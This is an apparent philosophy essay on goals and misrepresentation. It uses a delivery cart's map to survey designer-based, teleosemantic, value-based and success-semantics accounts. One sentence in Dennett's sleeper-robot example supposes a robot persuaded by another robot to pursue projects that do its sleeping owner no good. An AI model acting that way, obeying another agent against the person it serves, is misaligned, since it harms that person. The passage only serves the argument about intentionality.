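Beliefs can be false and desires can go unfulfilled, so a map and a stored goal that play the roles of belief and desire should be able to go wrong in the same ways. The cart's map and goal seem able to. If builders close corridor B–G overnight and nobody updates the cart's map, its memory will still list the corridor as open in the morning, and a porter will say that the map is wrong. But physically there is only a pattern of electric charge in the memory and rubble in the corridor. The laws of physics don't make the charge a mistake, just as the laws of mechanics didn't make Liebmann's slow clock wrong.

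The earlier definition of a map required the list to match the building, and a false list fails to match it. But the outdated list exactly matches the building as it was yesterday. We still need a standard that makes it a false map of today's building rather than a true map of yesterday's.

The standard of correctness can depend on things well outside the mechanism. *Naturalising Representational Content* (Shea, 2013) describes a device that takes two groups of shapes on a touch screen. It cuts each shape in the first group into as many pieces as there are shapes in the second, cuts each shape in the second into as many pieces as there are shapes in the first, and then joins the pieces in pairs. Two shapes with a total area of 10 square centimetres and three with a total area of 12 come out as 2 × 3 = 6 shapes with a total area of 10 + 12 = 22. A teacher could use this device to show children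 how to multiply, and a printer could use it to add up the ink that two patterns need. If a fault fuses two of the output shapes, the teacher gets the wrong answer, 5, but the printer still gets the right total, 22.

Philosophers have looked to the cart's designer, its history, its own good and its mechanism for the standard that makes its map false and its goal missed. We can test each proposal by asking whether the map is also false in the copy that a storm assembled by chance in a scrapyard. The copy has the same circuits, list and letter G as the cart. If it happens to roll through an open door and stop at A, it will set off for B and run into the same rubble.

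### The designer

The philosopher John Searle held that machines have only derived intentionality, meaning that their internal states, like words on a page, are about things only because people give them a meaning. On this view, the letter G stands for room G because a programmer chose it to. The entry for B–G is false because the people who keep the map meant it to list the corridors as they are. The scrapyard copy's list means nothing because nobody meant anything by it.

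If Searle is right, premise 4 of the no-mystery argument is false. The cart's map could do everything a belief does and still not be a belief, because a belief has original intentionality, which nobody had to give it. Jerry Fodor thought that the mind works like a computer, but he agreed with Searle about artefacts. When Daniel Dennett suggested discussing a vending machine that accepts a worthless metal disc, Fodor told him that the case was irrelevant because artefacts have no original intentionality.

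Dennett centred his reply on the vending machine. When someone inserts an American quarter, the machine enters a state he called Q and accepts the coin. A metal disc of the right size and weight also puts it into Q, and we are justified in calling this a mistake only because the owners want quarters. Dennett then imagined moving the machine to Panama, where the quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 came from the same stock as American quarters, and ordinary vending machines cannot tell the two apart. In Panama the machine is right to accept a quarter-balboa and wrong to accept an American quarter, though nothing inside it has changed.

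The first coin in Panama is a harder case. Dennett thought that if the holder of the local Pepsi franchise had chosen the machine because it could detect quarter-balboas, its acceptance of them would count as correct from the start. If the machine had arrived through a shipping error, its first acceptance would mean nothing, and its states would acquire their new meaning only when somebody noticed that it was useful and put it to work.

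Searle and Fodor could agree with all this, since the machine is an artefact. Dennett went further and claimed that people are no different. He imagined someone who wants to sleep until the year 2401 and builds a robot to carry their sleeping capsule around, find energy and avoid danger. The sleeper cannot steer, so the robot has to make its own plans and alliances. Another robot might persuade it to take up projects that do the sleeper no good. On Searle's view, the robot's plans are about things only by way of the sleeper's purposes. Richard Dawkins had described all living things, people included, as survival machines for their genes. Dennett concluded that if the robot's intentionality is derived because it exists to preserve something else, ours is derived too.

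The parallel is imperfect, because the sleeper has intentions and genes have none. Dennett said that there is no representation in natural selection, so our thoughts cannot get their meaning from it the way words get theirs from a writer. This weakens Searle's position more than Dennett's. If nobody gave our thoughts their meaning, an unthinking process was enough to produce meaningful thoughts, and Searle needs a further reason why no such process could do the same for a machine. His reason was that brains have causal powers that programs lack. That may be so, but it doesn't explain what makes one brain state true and another false.

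Dennett's position has its own drawback. He thought that when it is unclear what a designer or natural selection favoured a state for, there is no fact about what the state means. He imagined taking a man to a planet with animals that look just like horses but belong to another species. Fodor and Searle think that when the man looks at one, there is a fact about whether he mistakes it for a horse or has begun to think about the other species, even if nobody can find out which. Dennett thought there may be no such fact, as with the vending machine's first coin in Panama.

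### What the state was recruited for

Fred Dretske tried to find a standard for error in an animal's own past. A doorbell's ring normally indicates that somebody is pressing the button, but if a short circuit sets the bell off, the ring does not indicate this. This kind of indication cannot be mistaken, because it depends on what is actually connected to what. A mistake requires something that the ring is *supposed* to indicate. People gave the doorbell its function, but Dretske was looking for functions that nobody had assigned, and he thought learning could create them. If an animal learns to let an internal state control its movements because of what that state indicates, the state acquires the function of indicating that thing.

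A cart could learn this way if it had a vibration sensor that responds to a ramp near C and a program that changes the cart's speed after parcels fall off. Over a month, the program would come to slow the cart whenever the sensor responds. The sensor would have come to control the speed because it indicates a ramp. If a loose tile later set off the sensor, the cart would represent a ramp where there is none.

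Fodor objected that this depends on when the learning ends, and he questioned whether it has a definite end. If the tile had come loose in the first week, the sensor would have learned to indicate ramps or loose tiles, and the tile would not have caused a false alarm. The theory also implies that no animal can have beliefs before it has learned anything. Dretske accepted this, because he thought there were no innate beliefs. He also thought that Dennett's robot might acquire original intentionality by learning, but could not have it on leaving the workshop. By the same reasoning, a map that programmers typed in has only derived content, while a map that a cart learned for itself might have original content. Premise 4 would then be false as it stands, because what a state does now would not be enough to make it a belief.

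Ruth Millikan looked at the systems that use a representation rather than the events that cause it. Her theory and Dretske's are both teleosemantic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, the content of a mental representation in such theories depends at least partly on functions, such as those of the systems that use it.

Shea explains her standard example, the honeybee's dance. A forager returns to the hive and dances, and other bees fly to a place that depends on the pattern of the dance. In the past, a given pattern helped hives to survive when the bees flew to a particular place and found nectar there. The dance therefore directs bees to fly to that place, and it is true if there is nectar there, so it has both directions of fit. If a herd of cows has meanwhile eaten the flowers, the dance is false, although every bee has behaved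 normally.

A representation can be false most of the time. Millikan pointed out that sperm exist in order to fertilise eggs, although nearly all of them fail. Similarly, an alarm call that is false 99 times in 100 can still mean that there is a hawk, if the one true call kept the birds alive. A theory based only on correlation would have trouble explaining this, because the call occurs far more often without a hawk than with one.

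In the cart, the route program is the map's user. A firm could build carts with slightly different programs and keep copying the ones that deliver the most parcels, without anybody reading the code. After ten rounds, an engineer might find that the programs place a certain mark beside some corridors and then avoid them. The mark would have spread because carts could not get through those corridors, so avoiding them saved time. On Millikan's account, the mark means that the corridor is impassable, although nobody decided that it should.

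The theory suits bees better than people. Shea notes that human beliefs may feed into general-purpose reasoning, which makes it hard to find a condition that each belief needs to perform its own function. Natural selection also did not favour our ancestors for using beliefs such as "the shop is open".

### Flies and small dark things

Frogs have cells in their eyes that respond to small, dark, moving things, and these cells help them catch flies. But a frog will also snap at a lead pellet. If the signal from its eye means "fly", the signal is false, but if it means "small dark moving thing", the signal is true, even though the pellet isn't food. The signal is also true if it means "fly or pellet". We can make every signal true by adding enough alternatives to its meaning, and then frogs never misrepresent anything. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

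The frog's evolutionary history does not obviously settle whether its signal means "fly" or "small dark moving thing", because most of the small dark moving things around its ancestors were flies. Suppose an ancestral frog snapped at 1,000 such things, of which 980 were flies and 20 were drifting seeds. A frog with either signal would make the same snaps, catch the same flies and leave the same number of tadpoles, so selection could not favour one over the other.

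Millikan can reply that the seeds did nothing to keep frogs alive. Only the snaps that brought food help explain why frogs still have such eyes, so the signal means something like "frog food", and snapping at a pellet is a mistake. Karen Neander, another defender of teleosemantics, thought that the cells' function is to respond to small, dark, moving things, so the eyes of a frog that snaps at a pellet are working properly. PhilPapers' *teleological accounts of mental content* calls this indeterminacy of functions the main objection to such theories, and says their leading defenders answer it differently.

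Dennett discussed a similar case from the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg. Many animals, from fish to people, have cells that respond to patterns with a vertical axis of symmetry. Before there were churches and suspension bridges, the only common things with this symmetry were other animals facing the viewer. A response from these cells might therefore mean "vertical symmetry", "something is looking at me", or "predator, rival or mate". Dennett thought that once we know what the cells do for the animal, there is no further fact about which of these is exactly right.

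That is easy to accept for frogs, since nothing a frog does depends on the difference between a fly and a morsel of food, but it is harder to accept for people. An entomologist can believe that something is small, dark and moving without believing that it is a fly. In a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, an online discussion of these theories, the philosopher Frances Egan argues that no existing naturalistic account picks out content as fine-grained as we assume mental representations have. Perhaps the entomologist's other beliefs supply some of the missing detail, because she will draw different conclusions from the two thoughts. But if every conclusion she might draw helps to determine what she means by "fly", no two people mean quite the same thing by it. Shea reports that attempts to identify which conclusions determine meaning have had little success, except perhaps for logical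 words such as "and".

The cart has a version of the frog's problem. It marks a corridor as closed whenever its bumper hits an obstacle. A porter might prop a mattress across B–G for five minutes, and the cart might run into it. The mark it makes might then mean that the bumper hit something there, which will always be true, or that carts cannot get through, which stops being true when the porter takes the mattress away. Millikan would choose the second meaning, because the mark keeps the route program avoiding the corridor, and avoiding it is useful only while carts cannot get through.

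### Functions without a planner

Dretske and Millikan explain error by what a state is *for*. If being for something is itself a kind of purpose, they have explained one purpose by another. They reply that selection can produce functions without anybody having a purpose. Capraru, in *Teleological functional explanations*, gives the example of an animal's heart. The animal exists partly because its ancestors had hearts that pumped blood and kept them alive. Nobody planned this, and every cause comes before its effect.

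The story explains why there are hearts, but it is less clear that it explains why a heart that stops is doing something wrong. Capraru follows Millikan in using "norm" for "any kind of measure from which actual departures are possible", so even an average is a norm. But a woman who is two metres tall departs from the average without being a mistake. The history of hearts adds something to an average, because hearts exist as a result of pumping, whereas nobody exists because they are of average height. Still, an opponent can say that a stopped heart only differs from the hearts that explain its existence. Capraru accepts that this kind of norm is not an "ought".

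Functions can also be lost. Ostriches have wings partly because their remote ancestors flew, but the wings are no longer for flying. A historical theory therefore has to explain how long a function lasts after it stops mattering, which is roughly the problem of the vending machine in Panama.

The scrapyard copy is a more famous difficulty. Nothing recruited its list for anything, so on these theories the list is not false, even though it leads the copy into the same rubble as the original. Donald Davidson described a human version in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, produces an exact physical copy of him, which philosophers call Swampman. Swampman talks and behaves just as Davidson did, but if content needs a history, none of his thoughts is about anything. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* mentions an informal survey of philosophers who favour naturalistic theories, in which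 Swampman was the main thing stopping them from accepting teleosemantics.

Capraru accepts that Swampman's organs have no functions. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, offers a compromise on which Swampman's states can come to have content if they persist because of the right kind of cause. If the hospital's staff keep the scrapyard copy because its map helps it deliver parcels, the map could acquire content in much the same way.

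Other defenders reply that a theory of what beliefs actually are need not cover accidents that will never happen. This reply is less convincing because the same difficulty arises whenever a useful mutation first appears. A new kind of cell might let one fish detect a predator that no other fish can, even though the cell has no history of selection.

### Something at stake

Hans Jonas objected in 1953 that a servomechanism has no stake in its target. As Nahas explains, Jonas used the example of a patient whom Rosenblueth and colleagues had compared with an overcorrecting machine. The patient's shaking counts as a failure because he is trying to drink. The machine swings in the same way, but Jonas saw nothing that it was failing to get. He thought that describing feedback between senses and movements assumes a purpose without explaining it. A pilot who merely follows orders may resemble a servomechanism,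 but then the purpose is his commander's, and its origin still has to be explained.

Jonas ended this regress with living things. A stone continues to exist without doing anything, but an organism has to keep taking in matter and energy or it dies, so things can go well or badly for it whatever anybody else thinks. Georges Canguilhem, a French philosopher and physician whom Nahas also discusses, similarly argued that illness exists because people feel sick, not because doctors find them unusual. He also observed that organisms can set new norms for themselves when circumstances change, whereas the cart's target stays at zero drift until somebody changes it.

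Bedau proposes, more simply, that a system is goal-directed only if it is of value to something. He supports this with the marble in the bowl. If an animal had a marble and bowl in its head as an organ of balance, or if somebody used them to measure how stable a surface was, the marble would have a function and contribute to a goal. It would roll exactly as before, but its rolling would now benefit something. Being part of a larger system would not be enough, since a complicated solar system may contain simple equilibrium systems and still have no goals.

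By "good for", Bedau means more than "tends to preserve". Water is good for a plant, which can be better or worse off regardless of what anybody wants from it. Water also keeps the vortex in a draining bath going, but it isn't good for the vortex, because a vortex has no interests. On this view, the cart is goal-directed because it benefits the people who want their parcels. The scrapyard copy has no goal as long as it benefits nobody, but a chance copy of a rabbit would have interests from the first moment. This is easier to believe than what the historical theories imply about Swampman.

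Many people think that science describes a world without values, so they will suspect that goals which depend on value are not part of nature. Bedau answers that he needs only the ordinary kind of value that water has for a plant, and that botanists can find out whether a plant is healthy. His theory might also seem circular if what is good for a thing depends on its natural function. He replies that other theories of value are available, and that even two concepts which explain each other can be informative. That may be true, but it would not satisfy an engineer who hoped to derive the cart's goal from a description of its parts.

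Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, try to derive such norms from how living things are organised. The liver, lungs and blood vessels need the heart to pump, and the heart needs them. Pumping is the heart's function because the rest of the body depends on it to keep going. This dependence also determines how fast the heart should pump at a given moment. The account does not depend on ancestry, so Swampman's heart would have a function from its first beat.

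Barandiaran and Rama extend the idea to behaviour. An action is teleological if the agent begins it in relation to a goal, compensates for disturbances or tries other strategies along the way, and ends it appropriately, whether by registering success, persisting or coherently giving up. The cart did something like this when it was sent to the demolished room, tried the other corridor and stopped after finding no route left. But they also require a network of habits that sustain one another and the agent, and the cart's wheels and memory would last just as long if it never delivered a parcel. A cart that had to find its own charger would come a little closer, because a false map could leave it with a flat battery.

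Capraru gives two problem cases for such accounts. The function of sperm concerns the next generation, not the survival of the body that makes them. The parasite *Toxoplasma gondii* changes the behaviour of infected mice in ways that help it spread. This change preserves neither the mouse nor the combination of mouse and parasite, yet its function is plainly to spread the parasite.

Even if an organism's own good explains what it is for a goal to matter, it does not explain truth. Bertrand Russell once survived a plane crash because he had moved to another part of the cabin to smoke. If he had moved because he wrongly believed the view was better there, that false belief would have saved his life. A frog that mistakes a single lead pellet for food and swallows it may still live to a good age.

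Barandiaran and Rama look for error in clashes between an agent's own goals and movements, rather than relying on survival alone. They analyse a well-known mistake that babies make. A baby who has found a toy in one place several times, and then watches somebody hide it in another, often reaches for the first place again. The reaching conflicts with the baby's own goal of getting the toy, so we can see that something has gone wrong without asking what is good for the baby. But we can't tell from this conflict between a movement and a goal whether the baby has a false belief about where the toy is, or has a true one and reaches out of habit.

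### What the comparator registers

The remaining possibility is that the standard is inside the machine. When the cart is 4 cm to the right of the centre line and its reference value is zero, its error signal is −4, regardless of who designed it or what it is good for. The scrapyard copy has the same error signal in the same position. The difference between missing and hitting the centre line is therefore a physical difference in the machine, and it shows in what the machine does next.

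This partly answers Jonas. A servomechanism that swings past its target is failing to do something, since its own error signal has not gone to zero. Jonas could reply that it doesn't matter to the machine whether the signal is zero. That seems right, but a standard can exist even if nobody cares about it.

The steering comparator does not check the map's list of corridors against the building. The route program does something like this when the bumper meets an obstacle in a corridor that the map lists as open. An entry is not necessarily false just because such a mismatch makes the program change it, since the fault may be in the bumper rather than the map.

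| B–G on the map | B–G in the building | What happens | Does the program register a mismatch? | Is the entry false? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open | Blocked | The bumper hits rubble | Yes | Yes |
| Open | Clear | The bumper sticks | Yes | No |
| Open | Blocked | The cart never goes there | No | Yes |
| Closed | Clear | The cart never goes there | No | Yes |

The program's result would match the porter's judgement only in the first row. In the second, the program replaces a true entry with a false one. The false entry in the last row remains because the cart avoids the corridor where it could be corrected. A defender could instead call an entry false if a *working* bumper would register a mismatch, but that definition still depends on functions, because a working bumper is one that does what bumpers are for.

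### Success in action

Frank Ramsey suggested another standard in 1927. A chicken that refuses to eat a certain kind of caterpillar after some unpleasant experiences may be said to believe that they are poisonous. Its belief is true if refusing them is useful, that is, if they are poisonous. In 1990, J. T. Whyte developed this idea into success semantics, the theory that a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that actions based on it will fulfil the agent's desires.

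One entry in the cart's map lists B–G as open. If we ignore the cart's ability to replan when it meets an obstacle, a trip from G to B succeeds only if B–G is open, and a trip from A to G by way of B succeeds only if A–B and B–G are both open. Every trip that relies on the entry needs B–G to be open, so that is the entry's truth condition. A charged battery is not part of that condition, because trips that rely on other entries need one too. Shea separates the conditions for a bee's success in a similar way. The bees have to be on Earth whichever dance they follow, but each dance also requires nectar at a location specific to that dance.

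The method also works for lengths if the cart has the further goal of keeping its journeys short. On the map, the route through B is 20 metres long. Let a be the true length of A–B in metres, and suppose that B–G really is 10 metres long. If the route through C is 21 metres long, the cart goes through B, which is shorter only if a + 10 is less than 21, so a must be less than 11. If the route through C is 19 metres long, the cart goes through C, which is shorter only if a + 10 is more than 19, so a must be more than 9. Alternatives closer to 20 metres narrow the range further, until only 10 is left.

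Success semantics gives the right answer in every row of the table. In the second row, the entry is true because a trip through B–G would have succeeded if the bumper had not stuck. In the last row, the entry is false because it makes the cart take the long way round. Success semantics also implies that the scrapyard copy's map can be false straight away, since the copy would reach G in the same conditions as the original.

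But the theory relies on a notion of success that the comparator can only partly supply. When a faulty distance counter makes the cart stop at the linen cupboard, just before room G, the cart still registers its trip as complete. We could say that its letter G stands for the room, so its map is correct, its counter is faulty and it has missed its goal. We could also say that the letter stands for the linen cupboard and that nothing has gone wrong. Whether the trip succeeded depends on which place was the goal, so we need to know the goal before we can use success to interpret the map.

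The other theories can determine the goal. The operator meant the room, the programs spread because earlier carts reached rooms, and the person who benefits is waiting in the room for a parcel. Millikan's theory already combines success semantics with evolved functions because, as Shea puts it, content is a success condition and success is the performance of an evolved function. Success semantics is therefore better as a theory of what makes a map true, once something else has determined the goal, than as a theory of both maps and goals. Shea suspects that no single account of content will fit every kind of system.

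The scrapyard copy, even with the same counter, would have no operator, no ancestors and nobody waiting for a parcel, so there would be no obvious reason to say that it had missed the room rather than reached the cupboard. Dennett's conclusion that there is no fact of the matter seems right for this machine. It seems less right for Swampman, because if he set out for room G and opened the linen cupboard, he would look at the sign, swear and try the next door.

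## Whether goals explain anything that causes do not

Suppose B–G is shut and a porter asks why the cart turned towards C. An engineer could describe the charges in the memory and the currents in the motors, or she could say that the cart is trying to get to G. According to the no-mystery argument, nothing special lies behind the second answer. Opponents who deny this might mean that purpose has a non-physical cause, that it follows laws nobody could derive from mechanics, or only that the second answer explains something the first leaves out.

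The engineer finds a physical cause for every step in the cart's behaviour, which counts against a non-physical cause in machines. This would not have persuaded Hans Driesch, who argued that living things do what no machine could. He had separated the two cells of a dividing sea urchin egg and watched each grow into a complete larva, whereas a cart cut in half cannot make deliveries. Biologists now explain much of this development by chemical signals between cells, without appealing to Driesch's entelechy. The idea of underivable laws has had more careful defenders.

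### A law with nothing beneath it

The philosopher Charles Taylor (not the Richard Taylor who criticised the cyberneticists) defended teleological laws in *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964). Under such a law, as he understood it, an act occurs whenever the state of the system and its surroundings makes it necessary for a certain goal, and it occurs because it is necessary for that goal. Such a law might be basic, meaning that no mechanical law explains why it holds. An observer can check whether an act is necessary for a goal without believing in any extra ingredient, so Taylor was not bringing back the vital force. He thought that only evidence could show whether animals obey such laws, and that the evidence was still insufficient.

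We can write out Taylor's condition for the cart. If it is at A, turning towards C is necessary for reaching G in three situations, in all of which A–C and C–G are open:

- A–B is closed and B–G is open;
- A–B is open and B–G is closed;
- A–B and B–G are both closed.

This list gives the arrangements in which the turn is necessary for the goal, but it does not mention a goal. An engineer could use it to state an ordinary law, that the cart turns towards C whenever its map shows one of these arrangements.

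The physiologist Denis Noble made a similar objection to Taylor in 1967. In *Kathy Wilkes, Teleology, and the Explanation of Behaviour*, Noble (2022) recalls that Taylor's defence seemed to require that behaviour could differ without any corresponding difference in the nervous system. He found this hard to accept. D. H. Mellor also criticised Taylor in a 1968 note in *Mind*, "Two Fallacies in Charles Taylor's Explanation of Behaviour".

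Taylor replied to Noble that there need not be a physical gap. Each piece of behaviour might have its own neural state. The behaviour might still show an obvious pattern while the sequence of neural states showed no order that explained it. Noble answered that the dispute was then about concepts and no longer about evidence.

The cart illustrates Taylor's reply. Its five corridors, including C–D, can be open or closed in 32 ways. With G as the goal, turning towards C is necessary in 6 of them. With D as the goal, the cart should turn towards C in 8, and only 3 are on both lists. Someone who saw the two lists without knowing the goals might find them arbitrary. But a pattern visible only at one level is compatible with every case having a mechanical cause, so this reply gives up the claim that the law is basic. Bennett later based a theory of goals on Taylor's condition, which he treated as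 an "instrumental property" of an organism, roughly, being in a position where a certain act would produce a certain result. An organism can have that property whether or not the laws it obeys are basic.

The most direct evidence for Taylor's original claim would have been an animal that did what its goal required without receiving any information about the requirement. The cart doesn't do this. If builders shut B–G overnight and the cart receives no information about the closure, it still turns towards B. Tolman's rats also had to meet the barrier before they changed their route. Taylor could reply that the law concerns what the animal believes to be necessary, but then the act depends on a state inside the animal, and physiologists can investigate how that state works.

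Suppose physiologists knew exactly which laws nerve cells follow in a dish, and then discovered that the same cells in a living rat broke those laws whenever obeying them would have taken the rat away from its food. A basic teleological law would then be a serious hypothesis. Physiologists have reported nothing like this, although nobody has traced every cell in a rat on its way to food.

The cart shows that an act can reliably occur when it is necessary for a goal, and because it is necessary, in a system that mechanical laws fully explain. Flexible behaviour alone is therefore no evidence for a basic teleological law. The cart does not prove that animals are mechanical, so the possibility Taylor defends remains open. But there is little reason to believe it, because flexible behaviour was the main reason to suspect such laws.

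### If the nerves are enough

Norman Malcolm, an American philosopher influenced by Wittgenstein, feared the opposite, that a complete mechanical explanation would leave no room for purposes. In *The Conceivability of Mechanism* (1968), he imagined a finished science of the nervous system that could explain every human bodily movement except those caused by outside forces. Under its laws, an organism of a certain structure would make a certain movement whenever it was in a certain neural state.

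His example was a man who climbs a ladder because the wind has blown his hat onto the roof. The ordinary explanation relies on the principle that anyone who wants his hat back, and believes he must climb a ladder to get it, will climb one unless something counts against it, such as a fear of heights or a suspicion that somebody will take the ladder away. Malcolm argued, as Taylor had, that this principle is not a law of nature. If nothing counted against climbing and the man still stayed on the ground, we would have to say that he didn't really want his hat. A neural state and a movement are not connected by meaning in this way.

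Malcolm concluded that neural laws could not be more basic than the principle. He contrasted the principle with the connection between going without food and feeling hungry, which depends on a chemical condition in the tissues and would fail without it. The connection between wanting and doing cannot fail, he argued, so it cannot depend on anything neuroscientists might discover. Their discoveries could show that the principle applied to nobody, but not that it was false.

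Malcolm thought that a complete neural explanation of a man's movements as he climbed a ladder to get his hat would leave his intention with nothing to explain. If the man's neural states were sufficient for his movements, he would have gone up the ladder in the same way even if he had not intended to get his hat. Malcolm also concluded that nobody could then do anything for a reason, including assert that the theory was true.

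The same reasoning fails for the cart. The charges in its memory are sufficient for its turn towards B, but it doesn't follow that it would have turned towards B whatever its stored goal was, because the stored goal is one of those charges. If the goal had been D, the charges would have been different and the cart would have turned towards C. Similarly, if the man's intention is a state of his brain, then the reason and the mechanism are one state under two descriptions, and removing the intention would remove part of the mechanism.

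Malcolm anticipated this reply and thought it made no sense. He argued that verifying it would require discovering that the intention was located in the brain, and that no such discovery is possible. We could stipulate that an intention is wherever the matching neural process is, but we would not have discovered its location. An engineer, however, can discover where the cart's goal is by changing one state at a time, and she may find that her first guess was wrong. Finding an intention in a brain would be far harder, but it isn't obviously a different kind of task.

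He also objected that having an intention and being in a neural condition are different properties, even if everyone who has one has the other. Storing G and carrying the charge are different properties too, because another cart could store G on a punched card. But the reply requires only that, in this cart, the thing that stores the goal is the thing that carries the charge.

The connection in meaning between wanting and doing does not rule out a mechanical explanation either. A state that always sent the cart away from G would not be a stored goal of reaching G, since we identify such states by what they do. It is also true by definition that sleeping pills tend to make people sleep, but a chemist can still explain how a particular pill does it. Similarly, mechanical laws only have to explain why some creatures satisfy the principle about wanting and doing, not the principle itself.

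A harder question is whether the charge moves the cart because it stores G or only because it has a certain voltage. Suppose the chip treats anything above 2 volts as a 1. If one of the cells that hold the letter had been at 3.1 volts instead of 3.0, the cart would still have gone to G, but it would not have if the letter had been D. So the letter picks out what made a difference to where the cart went, while the exact voltages include details that did not. The two explanations are correct answers to slightly different questions. The philosopher Kathy Wilkes, whom Noble quotes, said she found it increasingly difficult to think of any real case in which the two kinds of explanation competed to explain the same thing. Williamson, in *Mechanism and Rationality*, defends the opposing view that they are incompatible.

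### Because it tends to

Larry Wright thought philosophers had become too suspicious of purpose. In *The Case Against Teleological Reductionism*, he complained of an "almost paranoid suspicion of teleological concepts" among empiricists after the quarrel over vitalism. In 1972 he proposed a formula that keeps Taylor's "because" without requiring basic laws. A system does B for the sake of G if:

1. B tends to bring about G; and
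2. B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

The second condition does not require backward causation, because the tendency it refers to exists before the cart turns. Turning towards B tends to take the cart to G because of the building's layout, which was in place before the cart set off. A surveyor measured the corridors, somebody typed the results into the map, and the route program used the map and the stored goal to choose the turn. If the corridor beyond B had led somewhere else, the surveyor would have recorded that and the cart would have turned another way. The tendency therefore helps to explain the turn through a series of earlier events.

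Past selection satisfies the formula without a map or a stored goal, since hearts beat partly because of what beating did for earlier animals. The cart that turns from habit satisfies it in a similar way.

These two ways of satisfying the formula can pick out different ends for the same behaviour. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, discusses Wright's example of freshwater plankton, which change depth over the course of a day. Experiments with artificial lights show that their goal is to keep the light around them fairly constant. Wright thought the function of the behaviour was to keep their oxygen supply constant. Okasha thinks the function is more likely to be avoiding predators, but agrees that it differs from the goal. The plankton respond to light, but the behaviour helped their ancestors survive because the right level of light usually comes with something else, such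 as safety from predators.

The formula can fail when the cart's map is wrong. If room G no longer exists, turning towards B does not tend to bring the cart to G, so the first condition is not met even though the cart turned in order to get to G. A defender could require only that the act leads to the goal according to the cart's map. That seems right, but it makes the formula depend on an account of what the map represents.

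Christopher Boorse found a counterexample to the formula. A hose in a laboratory springs a leak, and the escaping chlorine knocks out the scientist before he can mend it. The leak satisfies the formula because it tends to keep him unconscious and continues because it has that effect, but nobody would say that the hose is leaking in order to keep him unconscious.

Bedau's remedy is to make value part of the explanation. On this account, as Kodaj (2023) presents it in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, the heart beats in order to circulate blood if it beats because beating contributes to circulation and circulation is good for the animal. This excludes the leak. But Kodaj finds it hard to see how a value could be a cause of a heartbeat. Kodaj also gives the example of Steve, who counts the blades of grass in his garden for no particular reason. Steve's counting has a goal, although the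 result does no good to him or anyone else.

A better restriction is that something must have selected the act over alternatives based on their effects. The route program does this when it compares two routes, and natural selection does it over many generations. Nothing selected the leak in this way. A surviving leak doesn't produce more leaks like itself, even if dangerous leaks survive while harmless ones get mended. With this restriction, Wright's formula describes what the cart and the heart have in common, and every cause in it comes before its effect.

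### What the motor commands leave out

Even if the engineer can explain each turn mechanically, knowing the cart's goal can help her predict where it will go. Suppose the cart travels at 1 metre per second and sends its steering motor 10 commands per second. A 20-metre trip through B then produces a list of 200 commands. The list describes that trip exactly but is of little use for predicting the next one, when the cart may start a little to the left or carry a heavier parcel, or B–G may be shut. A porter who knows that the goal is G and that the map is correct can predict that the cart will reach G in all seven situations where it can. He can make the same prediction about a cart with legs, or one that stores its goal on a brass lever.

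When *The Explanation of Behaviour* appeared, many psychologists still hoped to describe behaviour as chains of responses. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990) reports Gerd Sommerhoff's observation about a rat that has learned where the food is in a maze. If somebody floods the maze and drops the rat in at the entrance, it swims to the food, using quite different muscle movements from those it practised. Sommerhoff concluded that when psychologists list an animal's responses, they are really listing goals. Similarly, a device that counts lever presses records that the rat pressed the lever but not which paw it used.

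Nagel's patient biologist could still predict each case from the positions of the rat's molecules, but like Dennett's Martians she would miss a pattern. The rat was doing the same thing in the dry maze and the flooded one. This was the sound part of Taylor's reply to Noble, and it supports the mildest claim about purpose, that goal explanations add something to mechanical ones. Nagel was right that they need not add another cause. But the two kinds of explanation differ in more than emphasis, because someone who knows the goal can tell which changes in the circumstances will alter the outcome and which will alter only the route.

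Noble's teacher, the zoologist J. Z. Young, discovered the squid's giant nerve fibre, which sets off the jet of water that carries the animal away from predators. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley won a Nobel Prize for explaining how impulses travel along it, which Young joked was like giving a prize to the typewriter instead of the author. Hodgkin and Huxley's equations show that a thick fibre conducts faster than a thin one, but to explain why the squid has such a thick fibre, we also have to mention escape. Escape is the fibre's function, and past selection can account for it, so the fuller explanation is still causal.

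Goal explanations can also be wrong, which is a reason to take them seriously. Okasha describes the *Portia* spider, which makes long detours towards its prey, sometimes losing sight of it on the way. The spider appears to study the ground and plan a route, but experiments suggest that it chooses its direction at each moment by a rule about the horizontal lines it can see. A biologist who assumed that it had a map and a plan would misunderstand how it finds its way, and would expect it to cope when the lines were misleading. So Noble was only partly right that Taylor's retreat made the issue conceptual. Whether a pattern counts as an explanation may be a conceptual question, but experiments are needed to find out whether the pattern exists.

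### What biologists do with goals

Okasha doubts that all the things biologists have called goal-directed belong in one category. A tadpole becomes a frog, an injured salamander grows a new limb, and a salmon returns to the stream where it hatched. Each process reaches a regular result despite disturbances, but we can learn almost nothing about the others from how one works. From an early age, people also tend to see intentions where there are none, so these processes may seem alike only because they remind us of someone trying to do something.

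He thinks they could form a natural kind only if they share an internal mechanism. A natural kind is a class whose members resemble each other in some important way, however we classify them. His best candidate for the mechanism is an inner representation of the goal that helps cause the process. The cart has one, in the modest sense in which its letter is a representation, and so do some animals. Whether a tadpole's genes represent a frog is much more controversial. If they don't, "goal-directed" applies to the tadpole and the cart in different senses, and a theory that fits one may not fit the other.

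Biologists also attribute goals to whole organisms when explaining evolution. They may say that worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers because they want the queen's offspring to survive instead. Okasha argues that a worker's nervous system is too simple for it to literally want this, and that "want" here refers to the behaviour's evolutionary function. One might then ask why biologists don't just talk about functions.

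His answer is that functions belong to individual traits, whereas a goal belongs to the whole animal. To treat an animal as if it had a goal is to assume that its traits all evolved to serve its reproductive success. This assumption can be false. In some male *Drosophila pseudoobscura* fruit flies, genes on the X chromosome destroy the sperm that carry a Y chromosome. The males produce far fewer sperm than normal, which is bad for the fly but good for those genes. An ant infected with a liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where it is likely to be eaten by a sheep, which the fluke needs to enter. Most of what the ant does helps the ant, but its evening climb helps the fluke, so a biologist could not explain the ant's behaviour by asking what the ant was trying to achieve.

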